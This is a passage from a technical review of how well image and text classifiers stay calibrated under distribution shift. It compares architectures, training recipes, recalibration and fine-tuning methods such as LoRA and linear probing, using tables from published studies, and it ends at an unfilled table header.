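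Mixup, another common ingredient, trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. According to *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025), mixup can improve accuracy and calibration, but strong blending can make a network underconfident. Softened and blended labels may therefore explain why the recent networks in Hekler and colleagues' study were underconfident.

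The largest survey of training methods is *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), which covers 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries. To isolate each method's effect, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and otherwise identical training. Distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities, improved ECE the most, even when the teacher was much worse calibrated than the student. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved ECE only slightly, which agrees with the BiT experiment. The survey used only ordinary photographs, so it didn't test whether either method helps under shift.

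### One architecture, several recipes

Galil and colleagues found that ViTs trained with the original ViT recipe or either of two later ones were better calibrated than every other model family. ViTs from three other sources, including the DeiT and DeiT3 recipes, did not show this advantage.

Galil and colleagues could not identify which part of the training recipe was responsible. Pretraining doesn't explain the difference, since one successful recipe used none and one version of DeiT3, which was in the unsuccessful group, used a lot. Both groups include recipes that used optimizers from the Adam family, and two of the successful recipes did not use advanced augmentation. The only consistent difference was batch size, which was 4,096 images in the successful recipes and 2,048 or fewer in the others, but the researchers doubted that this could have such a large effect. It is also unclear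 whether the original ViT recipe used label smoothing. Galil and colleagues list it as part of that recipe, but Minderer and colleagues state that only one of their families, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, used it.

The training recipe also changed how model size affected calibration. Galil and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between parameter count and calibration within each family. A positive value in the table means larger models were better calibrated.

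| Architecture | Training | Number of models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | The successful recipes | 31 | −0.67 |
| ViT | Other recipes | 26 | 0.41 |
| XCiT | Without distillation | 28 | 0.94 |
| XCiT | With distillation | 28 | 0.02 |

Across all 523 models, the correlation was close to zero because strong trends in opposite directions cancelled out. A trend found in one family on ordinary photographs may therefore not hold for the same architecture trained in another way.

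Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, and in Galil and colleagues' survey the best CLIP model, with an added linear classifier, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the other models. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, instead found their CLIP models overconfident on both ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R. They think the results differ because they used OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of the method, while Minderer and colleagues used OpenAI's original weights.

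The same study offers the closest match between a modern convolutional network and a transformer, a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters and a ViT with 87 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and were 85.5% accurate on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was better calibrated on ordinary photographs, as it was at most other sizes, and the two were close on ImageNet-R. OpenCLIP versions of the same architectures had a higher ECE on ImageNet-R than these two networks, even though they were more accurate there, so Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that training data and objective may matter more than architecture. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CLIP, because the other networks had been fine-tuned on the ImageNet classes.

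Vishniakov and colleagues' finding that ConvNeXt is better calibrated than ViT contradicts Minderer and colleagues' study, where ViT did better than the convolutional families. One reason is that ConvNeXt is a much newer convolutional network than BiT. Another may be that Vishniakov and colleagues used a ViT trained with DeiT3, one of the recipes that gave poorer results in Galil and colleagues' survey. Pinto and colleagues used ViTs from the original line, and on ordinary photographs their ViT-L/16 had a lower ECE than ConvNeXt-B at nearly the same accuracy.

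Researchers have compared architectures on a large scale only among small, closely related networks. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) measured calibration in 117,702 networks, covering about 39,000 designs, each trained on three datasets. All of the designs are variations on one convolutional template, so the results don't show how convolutional networks compare with transformers. Answering that question would require training ConvNeXts and ViTs with each other's recipes and testing them on shifted images after temperature scaling.

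## Whether good calibration on familiar data predicts it on new data

Developers usually choose a model before they have labelled examples of the data it will later be used on. If the model with the lowest ECE on familiar data also tended to have the lowest ECE after a shift, they could choose using familiar data alone. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually lead to better calibration after a shift. Minderer and colleagues, however, found that the image models with the best calibration on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on several shifted test sets. Both findings can be right because the two studies varied different things.

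### Comparing methods and comparing model families

For each dataset, Ovadia and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed only the method of producing confidence. The table covers temperature scaling, dropout (averaging many predictions made with random units switched off) and an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. They tested each method on 80 corrupted versions of the test images. A quarter of a method's ECEs lie below its lower quartile and a quarter above its upper quartile.

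| Images | Method | ECE, lower quartile (%) | Median (%) | Upper quartile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling beat the ensemble where calibration errors were small but clearly lost to it where they were large. On ImageNet, the ranking of dropout and the ensemble reversed in the same way. The reversal was most extreme on handwritten digits, where a method that learns a range of values for each weight had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones.

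A simplified case shows how such reversals can arise. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on familiar data and 10 points overconfident in every bin on shifted data. A method that lowers all its confidences by c points, with c between 0 and 10, gives an ECE of c% on familiar data and (10 − c)% on shifted data. If several methods differ only in c, their ranking on shifted data is the reverse of that on familiar data. Real methods do more than this, and ensembles also improve accuracy, but many work partly by lowering confidence overall.

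Minderer and colleagues compared finished models from different families, which also differ in accuracy and in how fast their calibration worsens. ViT and MLP-Mixer, for example, ranked well on both ordinary and corrupted photographs. The team found that if no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and ECE on ImageNet, none did on the shifted sets either. This is a weaker result than a stable ranking by ECE, because no model can beat the most accurate one on both measures, whatever its ECE. Within most families, the ranking of model sizes by ECE reversed under severe corruption. ECE on ordinary photographs was therefore more useful for choosing a family than for choosing a size.

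### A worked example with four text models

The four models that Desai and Durrett tested differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so they resemble Minderer and colleagues' comparison more than Ovadia and colleagues'. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For n models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

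where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the shift from SNLI to MNLI, with rank 1 for the lowest ECE, the calculation is:

| Model | ECE on SNLI (%) | Rank | ECE on MNLI (%) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.02 | 1 | 8.79 | 3 | 4 |
| ESIM | 1.33 | 2 | 12.78 | 4 | 4 |
| RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3 | 3.62 | 1 | 4 |
| BERT | 2.54 | 4 | 7.03 | 2 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation between ECE on SNLI and ECE on MNLI is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. A developer who chose the model with the lowest ECE on SNLI would have chosen DA, whose ECE on MNLI was more than twice RoBERTa's. The same calculation gives −0.4 for the shift from Quora to TwitterPPDB and +0.8 for SWAG to HellaSwag.

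Rankings of only four models are very little evidence, because even if the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.6 or lower would occur about one time in five, and one of 0.8 or higher about one time in six. The sizes of the errors are more informative. The four models' ECEs were within 1.5 points of one another on SNLI but rose by between 1.7 and 11.5 points on MNLI, so the small initial differences could hardly have determined the order on MNLI.

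The calibration ranking of image networks can also change between familiar and new data. Pinto and colleagues tested four networks with ImageNet-21k pretraining and similar accuracy. The rank correlation between their ECE on ordinary photographs and their ECE on sketches was −0.4, with Swin-B moving from last place on photographs to first on sketches.

### Methods that help on one kind of data and hurt on the other

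Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data in five of their eight tasks: chest X-rays, retinal photographs, tissue slides and two collections of everyday photographs. The trade-off was clearest for corrections fitted partly on unrelated pictures of textures. These gave much lower ECE on shifted data than the same corrections without the textures, but sometimes substantially higher ECE on familiar data. A developer who compared the corrections only on familiar data would often have rejected the ones that worked best after the shift.

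The amount of texture data also mattered. When the correction was fitted on about one texture picture for every ten ordinary ones, most methods reached a point where neither ECE could improve without the other getting worse. The best amount varied between datasets, and a developer without shifted examples can't find it by testing.

Yet the same study supports Minderer and colleagues, because fine-tuned foundation models had an advantage on both familiar and new data. Results on familiar data were therefore useful for choosing starting weights but not very useful for choosing a correction.

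Label smoothing causes a similar reversal in text. Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks each and found that smoothing raised ECE on familiar data in all six cases but lowered it on shifted data in five. For BERT, ECE rose from 2.5% to 10.0% on SWAG and fell from 12.6% to 5.7% on HellaSwag. Temperature scaling was more consistent, lowering ECE in all six cases on familiar data and in five on shifted data, although on HellaSwag it barely helped RoBERTa and did not help BERT.

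Recalibration can also make calibration worse when a model starts out underconfident. In the study by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling and three more elaborate methods all raised EVA's ECE, both under severe corruption and on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a much milder shift. Recalibration still helped ResNet-50 and ViT, which started out overconfident, on the rebuilt test set and, to a smaller degree, on ImageNet-A.

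The ranking of the correction methods also changed. Isotonic regression and splines, which fit a flexible curve from raw to corrected confidence, beat temperature scaling for all six networks on ordinary photographs. Their lead shrank as the corruption increased, and temperature scaling beat both for ViT at the highest level. A flexible curve can fit details of the familiar data that no longer hold after a shift.

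Language models show such reversals too. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested confidence corrections under shifts between groups of languages, between two sets of mathematics problems, and between sets of general questions. A version of the paper's method based on token probabilities had a low ECE on familiar data, but under each kind of shift its average ECE and Brier score were higher than another version's. Between the mathematics sets, it also did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities.

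### Accuracy carries over more reliably

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for thousands of image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. It applied the probit transform, which turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set among 219 models. On satellite images from later years, a straight line accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of task data moved it along the line.

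The four text models show the same contrast between accuracy and ECE. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their results. In the last column, a positive number means that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have a lower ECE on shifted data.

| Shift | Familiar ECE and shifted ECE | Familiar accuracy and shifted accuracy | Familiar accuracy and shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
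| SNLI → MNLI | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Quora → TwitterPPDB | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| SWAG → HellaSwag | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

For all three shifts, accuracy on familiar data predicted ECE on shifted data better than ECE on familiar data did. With four models this is only suggestive, but it fits the strong link between accuracy and calibration that Minderer and colleagues found on shifted images.

High accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict high accuracy on new data either. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance level, and 95% on slides from an unfamiliar one. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. Only some pairs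 showed a clear linear trend, with accuracy on shifted data rising as accuracy on familiar data rose. In others, models with almost the same accuracy on familiar data differed widely on shifted data, or all the models failed on shifted data. No pair showed a downward trend, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can produce one.

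Wenzel and colleagues also looked for common factors behind their measurements. One factor largely reflected ECE alone, separate from accuracy, which suggests that ECE on familiar data and ECE on shifted data have something in common. But another factor appeared only in the measurements on shifted data, so no test on familiar data could reveal it.

### What theory offers

Good calibration on one dataset does not guarantee good calibration on another, even if the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to both clear and blurry photographs, and is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the blurry ones. It is perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two, but 15 percentage points overconfident if all the new photographs are blurry.

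A developer who has unlabelled examples of the new data can sometimes correct for this by giving blurry photographs more weight in the familiar test set. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that such reweighting requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same and the familiar data to include every kind of input found in the new data. Data from a new hospital with an unfamiliar scanner could violate the second condition.

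Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, ask for more than calibration on one source of data. They require a classifier f to be calibrated on each of several sources e separately:

$$E[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\; e] = \alpha \quad \text{for every source } e \text{ and every output } \alpha.$$

Here Y is 1 or 0, for example ill or healthy, and f(X) is the predicted probability that Y is 1. The photograph example shows why several sources help. If 80% of the photographs in a second source were clear, the classifier would be right 89% of the time at a confidence of 0.8, so testing it there would reveal that it is miscalibrated. To be calibrated on both sources, it must give clear and blurry photographs different confidences, and it will then be calibrated on any mixture of the two kinds.

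In new data, a feature may also lose its link to the label, which is worse than a new mixture. For example, marks that technicians leave on X-rays may be correlated with illness in some hospitals but not in others. Wald and colleagues call such a link spurious. They prove that if Gaussian (bell-shaped) data has d spurious features, a linear classifier that is perfectly calibrated on more than 2d sufficiently varied sources must give all of those features zero weight, and will then stay calibrated on new sources of the same kind. The proof assumes unlimited data, and a network with thousands of spurious features would need thousands of sources, so Wald and colleagues treat the result as motivation rather than a guarantee.

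Their experiments suggest the idea can still be useful. They trained 300 models to classify coloured digits whose colour was a clue to the label in training but misleading at test time. Average ECE over the training sources correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the test digits. This dataset favours the method because it contains one strong spurious feature. But training networks to be calibrated on several hospitals also raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8% on tissue slides from a new hospital. In a larger set of tasks, Wenzel and colleagues found that better calibration on several sources was associated with higher accuracy under shift on some tasks and lower accuracy on others.

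For accuracy, Miller and colleagues offer a theory of their own. In their model, the inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, that random direction has almost no effect on any particular linear classifier, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}),$$

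where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 90% becomes 82%, and 95% becomes 88%.

This theorem does not extend to raw confidence. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged but makes it more confident, so two classifiers at the same point on the line can have very different ECEs. Temperature scaling on familiar data removes that freedom. A short calculation in the same setting then shows that every recalibrated classifier needs the same further temperature on the shifted data:

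$$T = \frac{\gamma^2}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, T is about 1.43, so all the classifiers are overconfident after the shift. They all had an ECE of zero on familiar data, so it can't be used to rank them. Any differences in their ECE after the shift depend only on their accuracy. Real networks and shifts are less regular, but the calculation shows how accuracy can help predict calibration after a shift when ECE on familiar data cannot.

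### When to rely on calibration on familiar data

When comparing model families, ECE on familiar data is most useful if it is measured after temperature scaling. Uncorrected ECE can mislead. In the study by Hekler and colleagues, ConvNeXt had much worse uncorrected ECE than ViT on ordinary photographs but was better calibrated after temperature scaling and under severe shift. A developer can use temperature scaling for the comparison without using it in the final system, where it may hurt a model that starts out underconfident.

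The expected shift should also be mild. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their networks on clear and corrupted satellite and aerial images. The rankings agreed less as each kind of corruption grew stronger, and by the third of five levels the ranking on clear images was of little use. Many of these networks were almost equal on clear images, so there was little difference between them that could persist under corruption.

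When candidate models differ little in ECE, it is usually better to choose by accuracy, as Minderer and colleagues showed with their cost calculations. Accuracy is a less dependable sign of good calibration among weak models. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, accuracy and ECE were strongly correlated among the 1,000 most accurate networks, but not among the top 4,000.

ECE on familiar data is a poor guide for choosing between recalibration methods, or between training methods that mainly lower confidence, so developers need some shifted examples. They can get these from data collected across several hospitals, regions or periods, if they keep the sources separate. Wald and colleagues suggest setting a minimum accuracy and then choosing the model with the lowest average ECE across the sources. Artificially corrupted copies of familiar images are easier to obtain but less informative,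 because Wenzel and colleagues found that results on them were closer to results on the original images than to results on naturally shifted images.

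## How the fine-tuning method preserves or destroys calibration

RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in hidden words, and its confidence in its guesses is fairly well calibrated. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) tested this on seven text collections, hiding 15% of the words, as in pretraining, and then 30% and 50%.

| Text | ECE, 15% hidden (%) | ECE, 30% hidden (%) | ECE, 50% hidden (%) |
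|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| SNLI | 2.99 | 3.65 | 5.80 |
| MNLI | 2.68 | 3.61 | 5.65 |
| Quora questions | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 |
| TwitterPPDB | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 |
| SWAG | 5.67 | 5.86 | 6.88 |
| HellaSwag | 3.18 | 3.44 | 4.82 |

Fine-tuning all of RoBERTa's weights to spot paraphrases among Quora questions raised its average confidence on Quora questions, tweets and Wikipedia passages as training went on. Confidence was highest on the Wikipedia passages throughout, and after three passes through the training data it was nearly 100%, although the passages have nothing to do with the task. Neither stopping earlier nor temperature scaling would have helped much. A temperature high enough to make confidence low on the Wikipedia passages would make it even lower on Quora questions, where the model's confidence is mostly justified.

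He et al. attribute poor calibration after fine-tuning to the loss of pretrained features. RoBERTa's pretrained features (the numbers it passes to its output layer) differ between questions, tweets and encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning for paraphrase detection favors only features that separate paraphrases from other pairs of texts. In plots of the fine-tuned features, texts from different collections were much harder to tell apart, so the output layer had little information about whether a text was unfamiliar.

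The masked-word results don't prove this explanation. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa doesn't output a confidence that two sentences are paraphrases, so fine-tuning can't have destroyed its calibration on that task. Wikipedia was also part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. A better test is whether fine-tuning methods that preserve the pretrained features give lower ECE on shifted data.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

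LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with q rows and s columns, the corrected matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where B has q rows and r columns, A has r rows and s columns, and r is small. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the network's features are at first exactly those of the pretrained model. Training then changes only A, B and the output layer. An attention matrix in the base version of RoBERTa has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. With r = 8, A and B have 12,288 weights between them, about 2% as many.

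Adapters and prefix tuning also freeze the original weights. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into the network, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors that the attention layers process along with the text.

Other methods train all the weights but hold them near their pretrained values $w_0$. Decay towards the pretrained weights adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$ to the training loss. Mixout resets a random share of the weights to their pretrained values at every training step, and the share was 90% in these experiments. Joint training has the model continue to fill in hidden words while it learns the task:

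$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{masked words}}.$$

One version hides words in the task's own texts. Another hides words in Wikipedia text and trains the model to reproduce the original RoBERTa's probabilities for them.

He and colleagues compared these methods on the three shifts from Desai and Durrett's experiments, averaging five runs each.

| Method | ECE, SNLI → MNLI (%) | Accuracy, MNLI (%) | ECE, Quora → TwitterPPDB (%) | Accuracy, TwitterPPDB (%) | ECE, SWAG → HellaSwag (%) | Accuracy, HellaSwag (%) |
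|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 → 4.06 | 79.87 | 2.44 → 10.09 | 86.15 | 1.38 → 8.80 | 42.99 |
| Adapters | 1.32 → 1.98 | 79.17 | 1.37 → 9.84 | 85.63 | 3.25 → 11.13 | 43.94 |
| LoRA | 1.28 → 1.70 | 77.52 | 1.05 → 8.55 | 85.51 | 5.12 → 4.38 | 43.17 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 → 1.53 | 76.09 | 1.46 → 8.02 | 85.26 | 4.20 → 5.76 | 42.86 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 1.71 → 0.87 | 78.35 | 1.25 → 8.01 | 85.28 | 1.29 → 8.21 | 42.73 |
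| Mixout | 1.70 → 1.14 | 78.82 | 1.17 → 5.75 | 83.69 | 0.78 → 7.52 | 45.15 |
| Joint training, task texts | 0.67 → 1.26 | 79.85 | 0.57 → 6.49 | 86.67 | 0.91 → 7.64 | 43.75 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia | 1.09 → 1.20 | 79.36 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 86.50 | 1.94 → 5.23 | 44.78 |

On MNLI, every alternative more than halved the ECE of full fine-tuning. None was more accurate, so the improvement came from better-judged confidence.

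The strongest support for the explanation comes from the TwitterPPDB results for joint training with Wikipedia. Assuming that full fine-tuning left RoBERTa overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 94% on Quora questions and 96% on tweets. With joint training, it was between 90% and 91% on Quora questions and at most 88% on tweets. Confidence therefore fell by 2 to 4 points on the familiar Quora questions and by at least 8 on the shifted tweets, while accuracy hardly changed. A general cut in confidence would have lowered the two by more similar amounts.

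However, the comparison gives joint training an advantage. He et al. chose its settings using validation examples from both the familiar and the shifted data, but they chose the learning rate for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by accuracy on familiar data alone.

The SWAG results are less favourable to the methods that freeze the original weights. All three raised ECE on SWAG, and adapters raised it on HellaSwag too. LoRA halved ECE on HellaSwag but nearly quadrupled it on SWAG, as would happen if it had made the model underconfident on familiar data. Small differences on HellaSwag mean little. Desai and Durrett measured an ECE of 11.93% there for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, against 8.80% here, and the two sets of runs differed only in details such as the learning-rate schedule.

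Mixup, which trains on blended examples, is another way to lower ECE under shift besides preserving features. It had an ECE of 1.37% on MNLI, 3.96% on TwitterPPDB and 1.86% on HellaSwag in results that He and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

A developer can also average the new weights with the pretrained ones after fine-tuning. Mixout resembles a random version of this. The closest evidence on calibration comes from *Model soups* (2022), which instead averages the weights of several fine-tuned models and finds that this improves accuracy. In a test with 20 models that differed only in their random seeds, averaging their predictions improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not. The test did not examine whether mixing in the pretrained weights would help.

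### Training the output layer first

Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged. The developer runs every training example through the frozen network, records its features φ(x), and fits only a new output layer, Vφ(x) + b, to the labels. Full fine-tuning usually starts with random values for V and updates V together with the rest of the network.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this simultaneous updating causes damage. A small numerical version of their argument uses a model with two inputs and the output

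$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2).$$

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced good features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so only v still has to be learned. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0.

1. Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and finds v = 2. The model is then correct for every input, including those with a nonzero x₂.
2. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps it ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Since x₂ is always 0, b₂ never changes. The output is now 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right on the training data and wrong elsewhere.
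3. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning starts the second stage at v = 2. The training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues call the uneven change in b₁ and b₂ feature distortion. Across ten image datasets with shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%). The two-step method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Full fine-tuning could beat linear probing under shift when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

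These results and the theory behind them concern accuracy. If we treat the output in the example as the logit of a two-class model, distortion can make the model overconfident or underconfident. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the correct probability is 50% and the fine-tuned model gives 68%. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the correct probability is 98% and the model gives 96%.

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured calibration under shift directly. They adapted pretrained ResNet-50 networks to three tasks. For CIFAR-10, they tested on two collections similar to it. For DomainNet, they trained on sketches and tested on clip art, paintings and photographs. For Living17, they trained and tested on different varieties of the same animals. Their calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence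 and accuracy, so their figures are not directly comparable with ECE.

| Task | Method | Accuracy, familiar → shifted (%) | Calibration error, familiar → shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 91.4 → 81.9 | 4.1 → 13.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.4 → 87.5 | 3.3 → 7.7 |
| | Two-step | 94.4 → 86.8 | 4.8 → 11.4 |
| DomainNet | Linear probing | 89.1 → 80.1 | 3.6 → 7.4 or 9.9 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 76.1 → 45.2 | 16.3 → 36.2 |
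| | Two-step | 89.9 → 79.9 | 4.3 → 11.0 |
| Living17 | Linear probing | 95.2 → 81.2 | 6.9 → 8.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.2 → 71.7 | 11.3 → 7.1 |
| | Two-step | 96.4 → 82.6 | 2.2 → 12.6 |

(The paper gives two different figures for linear probing on shifted DomainNet images.)

The two-step method never had the lowest calibration error on shifted data. On Living17, it was the most accurate method under shift but the worst calibrated, though it was by far the best calibrated on familiar images. Full fine-tuning's calibration error shrank under the same shift while its accuracy fell by more than 23 points, which suggests that it was underconfident on familiar images. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning did badly on both accuracy and calibration, and avoiding it mattered much more than choosing between the other two methods.

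Trivedi and colleagues also tried to improve the first step by training the output layer on slightly altered features, with the alterations chosen to change its predictions as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, this cut linear probing's calibration error under shift from 13.0% to about 6%. On DomainNet, it raised the two-step method's error from 11.0% to 20.2%, with almost no change in accuracy.

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) give a possible reason for the two-step method's poor calibration. During linear probing, only the output layer can reduce the training loss, so its weights grow large. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the overall size of these weights was about 31 after probing but only 0.8 after full fine-tuning. With large output weights, a small change in the features changes the logits a lot, so fine-tuning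 after probing distorts the features less. But these weights also inflate the logits and therefore the confidence. Dividing the output layer by a constant is the same as temperature scaling, which should undo much of the harm.

Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa, and their methods included LoRA with and without a probing stage. The table shows ECE before and after temperature scaling on RTE, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and WiC (word meanings).

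| Method | RTE (%) | BoolQ (%) | WiC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 21.16 → 5.13 | 13.63 → 1.83 | 25.88 → 8.85 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 21.72 → 5.48 | 18.93 → 2.41 | 29.47 → 7.68 |
| LoRA | 11.92 → 6.17 | 8.88 → 1.45 | 18.66 → 5.93 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 18.14 → 5.72 | 14.09 → 2.07 | 22.22 → 8.06 |

Probing before fine-tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) on all three tasks, but temperature scaling removed most of the increase. All the test data were in-distribution, so temperature scaling might work less well under distribution shift.

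### LoRA's mixed record

LoRA had the lowest uncorrected ECE on each of these three tasks. Its accuracy was 1 to 3 points below that of full fine-tuning, so its ECE advantage came from lower confidence. Temperature scaling removed most of this advantage and reversed it on RTE.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that LoRA always protects calibration. Tomihari and Sato show, for a simplified linear model, that feature changes contribute about σ²r times as much to LoRA's first training step as to that of full fine-tuning, where r is LoRA's rank and σ² is the variance of the starting values in its matrix A. How far LoRA moves the features therefore depends on its settings. Developers often use a much higher learning rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and He and colleagues used one 10 to 20 times higher.

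LoRA can also make a model badly underconfident. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa had an ECE of 1.8% on SNLI and a mean confidence of 96%, while two LoRA versions had ECEs of about 15% and mean confidences of 76% and 80%. The LoRA versions were far more likely to be underconfident than overconfident, because overconfidence would imply accuracy below 70%, and LoRA reached 90% on SNLI in the experiments by He and colleagues. This was a single run on familiar data, but underconfidence before a shift could make a model look well calibrated after it.

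*HypeLoRA* (2026) found that LoRA fine-tuning of a larger version of RoBERTa gave better calibration than full fine-tuning on two familiar datasets and worse calibration on two others. Bayesian versions of LoRA, such as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), can lower ECE further.

LoRA did not prevent severe overconfidence in a much larger language model. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions. The model was 92.8% accurate on ARC-Easy, with an ECE of 6.5%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell to 72.1% and ECE rose to 25.4%. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell by only about 2 points, from 99% to 97%, while accuracy fell by 21.

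A change of dataset is not always the main cause of calibration error. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set from the same source, the model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy had an ECE of 18.3%, only slightly worse than the 17.2% of a model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself. Most of the latter model's error came from difficult questions, which it answered with nearly full confidence even after training on similar ones.

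### The loss function

Changing the training loss can affect calibration as much as changing which weights to train. The table gives RoBERTa's results from Desai and Durrett's label smoothing experiments. Its last column estimates how much smoothing lowered mean confidence. The estimate assumes that accuracy stayed the same and that smoothing turned overconfidence into underconfidence on every dataset except HellaSwag, where the original overconfidence was larger.

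| Test data | ECE, ordinary labels (%) | ECE, smoothed labels (%) | Estimated fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 1.93 | 6.38 | 8.3 |
| MNLI | 3.62 | 4.50 | 8.1 |
| Quora (familiar) | 2.33 | 6.11 | 8.4 |
| TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 8.91 | unclear |
| SWAG (familiar) | 1.76 | 8.81 | 10.6 |
| HellaSwag | 11.93 | 2.14 | 9.8 |

A nearly uniform cut of 8 to 11 points in confidence would explain five of the six results. The cut helped greatly on HellaSwag, where RoBERTa was about 12 points overconfident, but made it underconfident on MNLI, where it had been less than 4 points overconfident. On this reading, smoothing did not make RoBERTa better at recognising unfamiliar text, unlike joint training with Wikipedia, which lowered confidence mainly on the shifted data.

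The right amount of smoothing depends on the shift, as in Minderer and colleagues' experiments. Roschewitz and colleagues used one smoothing strength for all eight of their image tasks because, in practice, they could not have tuned it on shifted data.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on ARC-Easy with LoRA and compared several losses. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already labels correctly with high confidence. IB-EDL trains the model to estimate the evidence for each label and discourages excessive evidence. Their own method, EUA-Cal, uses a copy of the model saved early in training.

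| Training loss | ECE, ARC-Easy (familiar) (%) | ECE, ARC-Challenge (%) | ECE, SciQ (%) | ECE, CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
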